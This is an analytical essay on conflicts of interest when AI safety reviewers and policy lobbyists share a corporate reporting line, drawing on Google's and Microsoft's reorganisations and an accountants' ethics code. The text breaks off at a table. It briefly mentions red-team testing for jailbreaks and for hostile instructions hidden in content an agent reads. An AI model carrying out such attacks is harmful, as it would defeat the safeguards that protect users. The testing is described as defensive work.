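# When internal ethics review and external lobbying share one corporate team

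## What do AI reviewers and policy advocates do, and where do their duties conflict?

Companies that build artificial intelligence employ staff for responsible-AI review and for policy advocacy. Reviewers check models and products for harm, assessing whether they meet the company's own ethical and safety rules, usually before release. Advocates work to shape laws, standards and official opinion in line with the company's positions. Lobbying is the part of advocacy aimed directly at officials.

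In some companies, AI reviewers and policy advocates share a team or answer to the same executive. Google took a step toward this arrangement in 2026, when it began moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from its DeepMind lab into its global affairs division, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The worry is that a reviewer may find something the lobbyists would rather not explain. How much that matters depends on what each group does day to day and who decides their pay.

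### A week in each job

Reviewers at Microsoft give extra scrutiny to what the company calls sensitive uses of AI. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records more than 450 such reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the same period. A product qualifies as a sensitive use if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or chances in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets healthcare first would qualify. Microsoft also treated Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and schedules meetings on a user's behalf, as a sensitive use.

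The reviewer then works out what could go wrong. For Cowork, the reviewers did this with Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack the company's own products to find weaknesses. The risks they listed included jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of its safety limits), malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, harmful content and inaccuracy. Somebody then has to run the tests, and for Cowork it was the team building the product.

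Testing is repetitive work. For MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft model that generates images from written descriptions, the testers first attacked the model with its safety filters off and got a limited number of harmful images. They then switched the filters on and tried again, using Microsoft's own collection of hostile prompts and then a public benchmark. In a final check on child safety, they found a small problem with prompts like "people jumping on a trampoline", which could produce images of children even though nobody had explicitly asked for them. The team tightened the filter, accepting that it would also block some harmless images. Google's equivalent team, the Content Adversarial Red Team, completed over 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

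At the end of a review, the reviewer must record a pass, a list of conditions or advice not to release. The safeguards on Microsoft's Cowork show what such conditions can look like. A user must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless the original instruction allowed it, and the agent refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft also ran an early-access programme for Cowork in March 2026 before its general release in June.

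The reviewer may well not make the final decision. At Google, as of February 2026, a Launch Review forum inside DeepMind approved model releases. In OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where AI developers describe their safeguards, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but someone still has to judge that the risk is that serious.

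A policy advocate spends less time on tests than a reviewer does and more time in meetings. Suppose a legislature publishes a bill on Monday that would require outside testing of large models. The advocate drafts the company's position, clears it with executives, then spends two days meeting officials and legislators' staff. On Friday, the company's response is due in a consultation, a government's public call for written comments on a proposed rule. The response needs to include how long safety tests take, how much they cost and what they have found.

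Senior executives also do policy advocacy. In July 2026, while still chief executive of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led self-regulatory body for AI, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. He discussed the idea with politicians in several countries. 赵 reported the proposal and these discussions in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

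Advocates go to reviewers for facts about testing. This is reasonable, since a consultation answer written without the reviewer would probably be worse. The two jobs have never been very clearly separated. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarises interviews with 17 "ethics owners", people whose formal role was to handle ethics inside a technology company or across the industry. Their work was similar but not identical to that of business-ethics, legal and sometimes public-relations staff, and it was also a response to outside pressure on the company. Job titles don't clearly distinguish the two jobs either, since "policy" can mean a company's internal rules for its models or the laws it wants from a government.

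### Four degrees of sharing

In the closest arrangement, one person does both jobs, testing models and briefing senators' staff. In a looser one, reviewers and advocates work in one team under one manager. The two jobs can also have separate teams whose heads report to the same executive. In the most distant arrangement, the jobs sit in separate divisions that share no boss below the chief executive.

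These differ in their reporting line, the chain of managers who set a team's budget, pay, priorities and promotions. The table assumes that managers control these things for the people below them, as is usual. A company can override any cell with a written rule, such as one that has a board committee set the head reviewer's pay.

| Arrangement | Reviewer's pay | Review budget | Publication of findings |
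|---|---|---|---|
| One person does both jobs | That person's manager, who judges both jobs together | The same manager; the person divides their own hours | The person drafts, the manager approves |
| One team does both | The team's manager | The team's manager, who can move money from testing to advocacy | The team's manager |
| Separate teams, one executive | Head of review, within limits the shared executive sets | The shared executive, who divides money between the teams | Head of review, with the shared executive settling disputes |
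| Separate divisions | Head of the reviewers' division | Head of that division, from a sum the chief executive sets | Head of that division, with the chief executive settling disputes |

Moving from a shared executive to separate divisions probably makes the biggest difference. A shared executive who has to answer for a failed lobbying campaign also decides how much testing the company can afford. With separate divisions, the head of lobbying has to persuade someone who doesn't report to them, and a disagreement can reach the chief executive unresolved instead of being settled inside one department. But the chief executive may want the bill to fail just as badly, so separation adds someone who can object, but not someone with no stake in the answer.

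I would trust an organisation chart least to show who influences publication. Under any of these arrangements, legal and communications staff may read a public document before it goes out, and an advocate who works three divisions away can end up editing a safety report.

### The self-review threat and the advocacy threat

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that sorts threats to professional judgement into five categories: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. The code puts no duty on AI reviewers, but its definitions fit their situation well.

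A self-review threat is the risk that someone will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work that they are relying on to reach a new judgement. The earlier work may be their own or that of anyone else in their firm or employing organisation. Because the definition includes colleagues' work, it covers nearly every internal AI reviewer. For example, Cowork's developers ran the evaluations of Cowork, so an internal reviewer who relies on those results is relying on a colleague's work. Separating the reviewer from the lobbyists would not remove this threat.

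Companies can reduce the self-review threat somewhat. In its 2024 update on AI responsibility, Google stressed the difference between "development" evaluations, which help a team improve a model, and "assurance" evaluations, which help the company decide whether the model is fit for release. If people who didn't develop the model run the assurance tests, they avoid reviewing their own work, though they are still reviewing their employer's. The internal council that evaluated DeepMind's projects had the lab's chief operating officer as one of its two chairs, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page as it stood in March 2026.

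There is decent evidence that reviewers come under pressure even when no lobbyists are involved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, and more than 120 of those studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Reviewers often had to work within timelines and budgets set by product teams or model developers, which left time for only surface-level checks, and leaders pushed back when the work cost money or threatened to delay a launch. Most of the underlying studies are interviews, so they record what staff said about the pressure but can't measure how many reviews came out differently because of it. Still, five of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

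IESBA defines the advocacy threat as the risk that an accountant will promote a client's or employer's position "to the point that the accountant's objectivity is compromised". This threat can arise without any self-review. For example, a developer might hire an outside consultant to test a model the consultant did not help build, and also to lobby against a testing law. The consultant would have no earlier work to protect, but would have a public position to defend.

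IESBA allows an accountant who works inside a company to promote the company's legitimate goals, provided the statements are neither false nor misleading, and says this usually creates no advocacy threat. But for accountants in public practice, who serve outside clients, it lists lobbying for legislation on a client's behalf as an example of what might create such a threat.

An AI reviewer falls between these cases. By contract the reviewer is an employee, like the in-house accountant. But when a company cites its internal reviews as a reason for officials or customers to trust a model, the reviewer's job is closer to an auditor's, and the stricter standard seems more appropriate. A company that wants to use the relaxed standard should probably cite its reviews less often in public.

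Strictly speaking, the advocacy threat applies to the person who does the advocating. A reviewer who never meets an official, but whose boss runs the lobbying, is affected indirectly, through worry about pay or promotion. IESBA would classify that as an intimidation or self-interest threat. The boss faces the advocacy threat directly and, in a shared team, may also approve the findings.

### When a finding contradicts the company's position

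Suppose a company has told a legislature that compulsory testing is unnecessary because its models give no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A reviewer then finds that the newest model does give such help once a user gets past its filters. The advocate can correct the statement, which is embarrassing and may lose the vote. The company can fix the model and delay the launch. Or someone can reopen the finding and ask whether the help is really "meaningful", whether the test was realistic, and whether the result needs another month of checking.

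Those are all fair questions to ask about a test, but the company's earlier statement gives the person asking them a reason to want a particular answer. Psychologists have tested whether arguing for a position changes what the arguer believes, but the incentive exists either way. A manager with no lobbying duties might also resist the finding because of the launch date. That resistance would normally fade once the product is fixed, whereas a statement to a legislature stays on the record.

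The advocacy threat can push reviewers towards severity as well as leniency. A company that wants strict licensing, perhaps because smaller rivals would struggle to comply, gains from an alarming result, so its reviewers would have reason to overstate a danger. The direction of the pressure therefore depends on what the company is lobbying for at the time. The self-review threat nearly always favours the product.

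A less obvious conflict is over regulation. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite regulation, including laws not yet in force, to persuade their companies to pay for responsible-AI work. An advocate who delays or narrows a law may therefore take away the reviewer's best argument for a budget. Reviews could then get worse even though neither person has done anything improper.

### Conflict of interest and proof of harm

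A conflict of interest arises from someone's position, whether or not it harms a review. IESBA says a conflict creates a threat to objectivity and requires accountants not to let it compromise their judgement, a duty that would make no sense if every conflict did so automatically. IESBA also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance, which is lost when a reasonable and informed outsider would be likely to conclude that someone's objectivity has suffered. An organisation chart alone can damage the appearance of independence, even though it can't establish what happened to a test result.

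Evidence of actual harm would look more like this:

- A draft rates a risk as high and the final report rates it as moderate. The change came from someone with lobbying duties, and no new test or corrected error lies behind it.
- Reviewers planned a test, an advocate objected to what it might reveal, and nobody ran it.
- A finding was ready before a vote or a hearing, and the company held it back until afterwards because of the vote.

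A shared executive, a shared budget or an advocate's right to read drafts shows only that someone had the opportunity to do these things. Staff fears don't establish that anyone did them either. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes such fears among Google reviewers but includes no altered finding. Fears from people who know the work still deserve some weight as a forecast.

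Even a dropped test does not by itself show that lobbying influenced a review. Product deadlines put pressure on reviews however a company is organized, so an investigator would have to connect the decision to the lobbying and not just to the launch. Editors also have good reasons to remove some material, such as laboratory details that would help someone make a weapon. IESBA's rule on presenting information depends on intention here: an accountant must not omit anything in order to mislead or to influence regulatory outcomes inappropriately. Showing intention requires dated drafts, test plans and messages, all of which the company holds, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Some harm would also leave no documents, because a reviewer who can guess the boss's reaction may never propose the test.

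## Where has Google placed its AI reviewers, and what changed in 2026?

Google has reorganised its AI reviewers at least three times since it wrote its first AI rules in 2018. It moved one team into a compliance office in 2022, sent others to DeepMind and to a Trust and Safety team around April 2024, and in 2026 moved about 90 people from DeepMind into the division that lobbies. But policy staff were close to the reviews well before 2026, and Google's head of global affairs was the first executive to explain the review system to the public.

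### The review system of 2018

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. They listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and four kinds of technology the company promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. At the same time, Google founded a central Responsible Innovation team to apply the Principles to real projects. The team drew on specialists already at the company and started with about half a dozen full-time employees, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021).

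By December 2018 the review system had three groups, which Google described in a blog post. Responsible Innovation made the first assessments and ran the process day to day. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including decisions that affected several products.

The groups had finished more than 100 reviews by then. For each product or business deal, reviewers estimated the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes. Most projects passed. Google changed some of its research on visual speech recognition (software that reads lips) to explain how it could assist people and what the models' limitations were. It also held back a general-purpose facial recognition tool that other companies could have built into their own software.

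Responsible Innovation's members, some of them part-time, included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists, lawyers and "policy and privacy advisors". "Policy" might mean internal rules here, but by 2021 Google listed public policy among the fields its network of reviewers and advisers drew on. So some people who knew the company's lobbying positions probably helped with reviews years before the transfer.

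Kent Walker, then Google's senior vice president of global affairs, wrote the December 2018 post, according to the technology news site WinBuzzer. Google's author page for him, *Kent Walker*, lists a later title, President of Global Affairs, and includes overseeing the company's engagement with governments among his duties. The page most prominently features a June 2024 piece in which Walker proposed seven principles for regulating AI and endorsed five bills in Congress.

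Walker's byline doesn't establish that the reviewers reported to him in 2018. Executives often announce systems that somebody else runs, and 9to5Google, another technology news site, noted at the time that Google had not publicly named the leaders or members of the three groups. But the byline makes it likely that Google saw its ethics reviews partly as something to explain to governments and the public.

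### Who had the final say

Who manages a reviewer matters less if someone else makes the decision. By 2021 Google had three levels of AI review. Product teams had their own specialists in privacy, user experience and safety. The review bodies above them included Responsible Innovation and separate committees for areas such as health and cloud computing. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives, was at the top.

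Some of these bodies turned down business. In 2019 a committee in Google Cloud considered products to assess people's creditworthiness. It decided that, with the technology and data then available, such a product could treat people unequally by race or gender, and it confirmed the decision in mid-2020. Another Cloud committee reviewed custom projects for individual customers. Its four senior executives had to agree on every decision, and it rejected many of the credit projects. Cloud eventually paused all custom AI work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks.

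The top council's record is more mixed, as one would probably expect from a group of executives. In 2018 it backed Cloud's proposal not to offer general-purpose facial recognition, and it later approved a much narrower tool that recognises celebrities. In 2021 it let research on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, continue cautiously, but ruled that none should launch without a full review under the Principles.

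Google picked these examples for its progress report, so they likely show the system at its best. Even so, they suggest that most of the pressure on reviewers came from the people who settled the hardest cases, who had products to ship and customers to win. A reviewer with no connection to lobbying would still have had to persuade them.

In 2021, Google gathered dozens of research and technical teams into an organisation called Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology, which was growing to 200 experts. It did this after a prominent researcher left, when it also changed how it reviewed research papers. These specialists mostly studied problems such as bias and built tools for measuring them. They are easy to confuse with the reviewers in Responsible Innovation, which ran the central reviews of products. In later reorganisations, Google treated the research and review staff differently.

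### The move into the compliance office

In 2022 Google expanded Responsible Innovation and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Compliance offices check that a company follows laws and its own rules. In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, Google said the move was meant to provide "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". It also called the move a sign that its approach was maturing.

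The reasoning is plausible enough. The EU had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and parts of what Google's reviewers did voluntarily were about to become legal duties. The reviewers had already adopted a new risk assessment method that borrowed from the compliance office and matched upcoming US and EU rules. But compliance staff usually check a product against an existing rule, and many of the harder questions about AI in 2022 had no rule yet.

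In one such case, reviewers saw that letting two Google image generators, Parti and Imagen, depict people could lead to deepfakes, violent images and pornography. Google therefore blocked the models from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, partly because rival systems allowed it. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether an existing classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, could spot the photorealistic ones. It could, so they relaxed the ban to allow people who did not look like photographs. This change did not address stereotypes. Google's tests suggested that Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to match jobs to conventional gender roles, and the company decided not to release it publicly at that point.

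This review changed as evidence came in. It shows why access matters so much to a reviewer, since nobody could have written the narrower rule without working closely with the people who had the models.

According to Google's 2022 *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, the Advanced Technology Review Council made the final decision on applications that might affect several product areas. By then the company had done thousands of reviews since 2019 and had more than 200 people working full-time to put responsible-AI practices into effect. Most projects in one set of fairness consultations got approval to launch as long as the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. LaMDA, an early Google chatbot model, went through eleven separate reviews.

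In its method for assessing risk, Google also told reviewers to weigh the harm of *not* launching a product, such as a medical tool that could have helped patients. That is fair to consider, but it is very close to the argument a lobbyist makes against a strict law, so a reviewer and an advocate at Google could use much the same reasoning without either having influenced the other.

After the 2022 move, Responsible Innovation answered to the head of the compliance office, but Google didn't name that person or the office's division when it announced the move. Some companies put compliance inside global affairs. If Google did, the move may have placed its product reviewers under the same executive as its lobbyists, or left them there. If compliance was separate, the move put more distance between the reviewers and the lobbyists.

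Google was meanwhile using the reviews in its advocacy. The same 2022 post that described the review process also described the company's talks with governments, in which Google argued for AI regulation that "supports innovation", explained its approach to responsible AI, and answered requests for information. Google was also leading an effort to write guidance at the International Organization for Standardization. It therefore had a reason to want the review system to look good, whichever team the reviewers belonged to, though this doesn't mean that an advocate changed a review.

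### The 2024 split

In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced another reorganisation. He wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it was meant to simplify decisions and help the company work better and faster. Google had created Google DeepMind the year before by merging its Brain research group with DeepMind, and it was now moving all the teams that built large models into Google DeepMind.

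The responsible-AI teams in Google Research also moved to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Pichai added that other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety team, where the company was investing more in testing AI. That team handles misuse and harmful content across Google's products. Pichai said the changes would clarify who was responsible for what and improve the flow of information between models, products and users.

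The move put the researchers under Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, instead of James Manyika, who oversaw Google Research. Laurie Richardson, vice president for Trust and Safety, signed Google's responsibility report for 2024. Pichai's announcement did not name the other responsibility teams that had moved, so Responsible Innovation may or may not have been one of them.

Moving reviewers closer to the models lets them hear about new capabilities early and test them while there is still time to change something. It also means they answer to an executive who wants the model to succeed. These staff already faced what the accountants' code calls a self-review threat, because they had always judged their own employer's work, but judging their own division's work is harder than judging another's.

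Pichai evidently thought the closeness was worth it. In 2026, however, Google moved a large responsibility team in the opposite direction.

### DeepMind's own ethics bodies

DeepMind had a separate history of internal ethics work. Google promised an AI ethics board when it bought the London lab in 2014. The board first met in early 2016, but its members and discussions remained secret, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017), citing the Guardian.

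In October 2017 DeepMind launched a more public body, a research unit called Ethics & Society. Legassick and Harding argued in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017) that technologists must take responsibility for the social effects of their work. The lab had recently faced criticism over its use of health data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017), the unit had eight staff and planned to triple within a year, with a group of outside fellows to advise it.

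DeepMind chose two people with policy backgrounds to lead its ethics research. Verity Harding had previously led public policy for Google's European business. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* described Harding as a former policy manager at DeepMind and Sean Legassick as a former policy adviser there. These accounts place the policy jobs in the past, so they don't show that Harding ran DeepMind's policy team and its ethics unit at the same time. The lab asked the pair to help technologists put ethics into practice, which is close to a reviewer's job. It also asked them to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI, which is at least related to an advocate's job.

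Ethics & Society's job was to study problems, while the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles. The council also advised research and product teams on their most important work. In early 2026, Google DeepMind listed the council's two chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from future systems with human-level abilities or better.

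The Launch Review forum, which approved new models, was a separate body. Products built on those models went through other reviews elsewhere in the company. Google also had an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which made recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities. According to Google, the council's agenda already included both technical safety and policy matters such as agreement on national and international standards.

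They may also have shared an executive lower in the hierarchy. Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography, lists Lue as vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs at Google DeepMind, in charge of the legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. If the biography predates the transfer, DeepMind already had the "separate teams, one executive" arrangement for at least some of its safety staff. If it is more recent, it describes part of the new structure.

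As the previous section described, Hassabis was promoting a new US-led body to regulate AI in July 2026 while still running the lab. DeepMind's reviewers therefore had a policy advocate at the top of their reporting line before Google moved them to global affairs. The old arrangement didn't fully separate review from advocacy, although a chief executive who sometimes advocates is different from a division whose job is advocacy.

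The table gives the most senior leader whom Google's own pages connect with each unit.

| Unit and period | Where it sat | Leader named |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Innovation, 2018 | Central team | None; Walker described its work |
| Responsible Innovation, from 2022 | Office of Compliance and Integrity | None in the announcement |
| Responsible-AI research teams, before April 2024 | Google Research | James Manyika |
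| Responsible-AI research teams, from April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis |
| Other responsibility teams, from about early 2024 | Trust and Safety | Laurie Richardson |
| DeepMind's responsibility staff, early 2026 | Google DeepMind | Helen King, below Hassabis |

Google has been fairly open about which committees exist and what they do, but much less open about who sets the reviewers' pay and budget, the details that matter most here. That is why Richardson's boss is missing from the table. It is reasonably clear how far DeepMind's reviewers were from Google's lobbyists before 2026, but not at all clear for reviewers in the rest of the company.

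### The August 2026 reorganisation

In February 2026 Google still presented Trust and Safety and DeepMind's responsibility staff as two units working together. Richardson and King (2026) jointly introduced that year's report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, each signing for their own unit. Google also put the report on its public policy website, under a heading about a shared agenda and next to a statement that the company's principles could help guide policy.

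Six months later, on 5 August, Google announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab and would report to Pichai. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), which contains both men's messages to staff, lists Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Neither message mentions the responsibility team.

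At a meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams were moving from DeepMind to Google's corporate reporting structure, according to two sources quoted by Cai (2026) in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Cai, a Reuters reporter, described the changes as a further loss of the independence that Google had been gradually reducing since it bought the lab. Google declined to answer questions about DeepMind's structure or staff concerns.

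Google was under heavy competitive pressure at the time. Co-founder Sergey Brin had urged DeepMind in April to move faster, after Anthropic previewed a powerful new model. By August, Google had delayed its own flagship Gemini model by two months because it lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, gave an even bleaker picture.

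In late August, Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that the responsibility team was moving to global affairs. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*, Woo had seen the internal email announcing the decision. The move was due to take effect in early September.

The team did some of the most sensitive testing at Google. It checked the company's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as helping someone make a weapon. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including how those interactions affect people psychologically.

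Results from that kind of weapons testing can affect whether and how Google releases a model. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. The framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of users. When Google released Gemini 3 in 2025, it published a report on how the model compared with the thresholds and why the company considered it safe to deploy. A finding that a model is close to a threshold is expensive for the company, and it could be awkward for whoever is telling legislators that the risks are under control.

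### What the staff objected to

Team members had two main worries, according to a summary of the Journal's account by Blueprint for Free Speech, a group that defends whistleblowers and free expression. They thought the move would make their research less independent and threats harder to detect. They also expected to no longer see what the Gemini developers were working on, which would make it harder to know what to study. DIGITIMES added that the concerns included cybersecurity threats in new models.

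Some of them asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The requests are better evidence of concern than comments on an internal message board, because people give something up when they change jobs. Google's reason for refusing is less clear. It may have wanted to keep an experienced team together, which would be sensible if it valued the testing, or it may have wanted fewer people in a lab that it was trying to focus on building models. In either case, reviewers who disliked the new reporting line could not stay at DeepMind by switching to research.

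Google denied that the move would affect its safety work. It told the Journal that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would help them better inform the safety of its models and products. This suggests that some of the other teams were already in or near global affairs, though Google didn't say which.

Google's statement addresses the worry about independence better than the worry about access, because being close to other responsibility teams isn't the same as being close to the people building Gemini. In 2024 Pichai moved responsible-AI teams to DeepMind to put them near the models, and the staff who objected in 2026 made much the same argument. Google may have had good reasons to change its mind. The teams may have been duplicating each other's work, or testers may no longer need to sit near developers if they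 get early access to the models. Google gave neither reason in its public statement.

The worry about access is also the easier one to check. The questions are whether the testers still get new Gemini models well before release, with the safety filters off when they need them, and whether they still hear about planned capabilities early enough to design a test. Google could publish dates for both without revealing anything dangerous.

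### What changed in the reporting line

Before September the testers and the lobbyists were in separate divisions, with DeepMind's head and the head of global affairs both below Pichai. Afterwards the two groups shared a division, and so presumably an executive who could move money between them. For the reasons given in the previous section, this is probably the most important step.

But staying at DeepMind would also have had problems. The team would have answered to Kavukcuoglu, whose main job was to help Gemini regain the lead over its competitors. If a weapons test had threatened to delay a model that was already two months late, the team could have faced intense pressure to reconsider the result. In global affairs, the testers at least don't work for the person whose launch they might delay. Someone mainly worried about commercial pressure could reasonably see the transfer as an improvement,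 provided the testers kept their access.

That view is weaker than it looks, because global affairs also has a stake in the launch. It has to defend the company's products to governments, and it may have promised them that a model is safe. So the testers have moved from a boss with a strong interest in releasing the model to one that cares less about the release but has a strong interest in what people say about it. That might not matter much when a test finds a problem that developers can fix with a better filter. It matters more for research on the psychological effects of chatbots, where the main result is often a publication and there may be no quick fix. If the new arrangement causes harm, it would probably appear first in the chatbot studies.

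Much also depends on whether the Launch Review forum has stayed in DeepMind. Neither Drecksler nor Blueprint reported any change to it. If it has stayed, the lobbyists' division does not decide whether a model is released, but it manages people whose results the decision may depend on. A worrying result would have to go from a tester in global affairs to a forum in DeepMind, and managers in both divisions could question or delay it. This separation could help, since the lab would find it harder to bury a finding from outside. It could also lead DeepMind to take the finding less seriously because the testers no longer work there.

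Outside testers offer some protection. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and got assessments from independent firms including Apollo Research. If Google's own team reported no serious weapons risk and an outside tester found one, somebody would have to explain the difference. The protection is limited because Google decides how much access outsiders get, and outsiders won't repeat every internal test. They are also unlikely to notice that a study is missing if nobody at Google proposed it.

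Alex Turner, a safety researcher whose departure from DeepMind in 2026 was well known, resigned in a dispute over Google's government contracts, not over the transfer. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes Turner's earlier effort, in February, to get Google to stop supplying the Department of Homeland Security. Turner approached Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, who suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. The resignation is evidence of how Google handles ethical objections from employees, but not of whether global affairs interferes with model tests.

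The press accounts of the transfer were written in the days before it took effect, so both the staff's worries and Google's denial are predictions. The team has now been in global affairs for about three months. The next few Gemini releases should give outsiders a little evidence, starting with whether Google's safety reports still describe the weapons tests in as much detail as the Gemini 3 report did, and whether the team keeps publishing research on chatbots when the results are unflattering.

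## How does Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI combine review with public policy?

Microsoft deliberately combined internal review and public policy before Google moved its testers into global affairs. Its Office of Responsible AI writes the company's internal AI rules, advises teams on their riskiest projects and has its own public policy team. The office is part of Corporate, External and Legal Affairs, which handles Microsoft's legal work and government relations.

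### Inside the office

Microsoft's job advertisement *Senior Strategist of Public Policy, Office of Responsible AI* (2025) gives the most detail on how review and public policy fit together. The strategist would help design Microsoft's positions on AI regulation, speak for the company in public, and prepare materials and training for the Government Affairs teams, who do the "local policy advocacy" in each region. So the office supplies many of the arguments that lobbyists elsewhere in the company take to officials.

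The strategist would also work closely with the office's other teams, including the one that reviews sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft wanted this person to bring lessons from its internal rules into debates about legislation, and to make sure new regulation informed those rules. The advertisement doesn't give the strategist a say in individual reviews, but it also doesn't describe a firewall, meaning rules that stop one part of a company from directing or editing another's work.

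Amanda Craig Deckard leads the policy team. Her title is General Manager, Responsible AI Public Policy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Amanda Craig*. She previously ran Microsoft's global cybersecurity policy team and had worked at the US State Department and Google, according to Microsoft's staff biography, *Amanda Craig Deckard*. Her career has been in policy, so the team is more than a few reviewers who sometimes talk to officials.

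Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, does some review work and some public policy work. In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Crampton described building and coordinating the company's AI governance as a primary responsibility of the office. Crampton has also met policymakers in the UK, according to Microsoft, which published an interview from the visit. In September 2024, Microsoft published a post on global AI governance by Crampton and Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president.

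Of the four arrangements described earlier, Microsoft's is closest to separate teams under one executive. Crampton runs both the reviews and the policy team, so the shared executive is much closer to the reviewers than at Google, where testers and lobbyists share a boss only at the top of a large division. That probably helps the reviewers in some ways, since Crampton's reputation depends on good reviews, while a head of lobbying might hardly think about them. But if a finding contradicted a public position, Crampton could settle the matter before anyone outside the office heard about it.

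### How a sensitive-use review works

A team that wants to build an AI system at Microsoft first describes it in an internal tool and names a "champion", a colleague who knows the company's AI rules and checks projects against them. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the system outside the company, trigger extra requirements. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* (2026), an article about how the company governs its own AI projects, describes a much more thorough assessment before release, in which the team must document the data the system will use, the harms it could cause and the protections against them. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security and privacy review sensitive uses and generative AI projects.

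Teams must notify the office of any sensitive use, such as the Cowork agent described earlier. Microsoft also has a list of restricted uses, for which the office has already set limits. In its report to the OECD, the company distinguished both from "unsupported" uses, which it did not design or test a system for and may advise customers to avoid.

The office sorts sensitive cases as they arrive, and the reviewers deliberate if no earlier case sets a precedent (Microsoft, 2021). According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the reviewers have backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law, social science and public policy. They can also consult a Sensitive Uses Panel of specialists from the company's research, policy and engineering organisations. "Policy" is as ambiguous here as it was at Google, so the panel might include Craig Deckard's staff or only people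 who write internal rules.

At the end of a review, the reviewers issue requirements, which often go beyond the company's general rules. For example, they reviewed Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary of a radiology report. The main worry was that the AI would put something in the summary that the radiologist hadn't found. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. In a private trial, more than 100 radiologists used it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged.

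The reviewers organized internal and external testers to attack Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot. One risk was that the system would imitate a real person's voice, so the product team added a check that blocks any speech that sounds too different from the voices the product offers.

These requirements changed the products, but they are weak evidence of the reviewers' power. Hospitals would probably have insisted on a radiologist's approval anyway, and few customers want a chatbot that suddenly copies somebody's voice. A requirement that lost Microsoft more business would be better evidence. Copilot Health, a health assistant launched in May 2026, comes a little closer. Microsoft limited it to selected US users aged 18 and over, to match the group it had studied before release. That gave up some users, at least for a while, but Microsoft doesn't make clear whether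 the reviewers asked for the limit or the product team chose it.

In its training material, Microsoft names the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters, so neither the reviewers nor Crampton makes the final decision in those cases.

### How many cases, and how many refusals

The review programme has grown quickly. Microsoft had handled more than 200 cases by January 2021 and about 600 by May 2023, when it published its policy paper *Governing AI*. Its 2026 transparency report puts the total since 2019 at more than 1,900. That means roughly 400 cases were added between January 2021 and May 2023, and roughly 1,300 after that.

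| Period | New cases | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|
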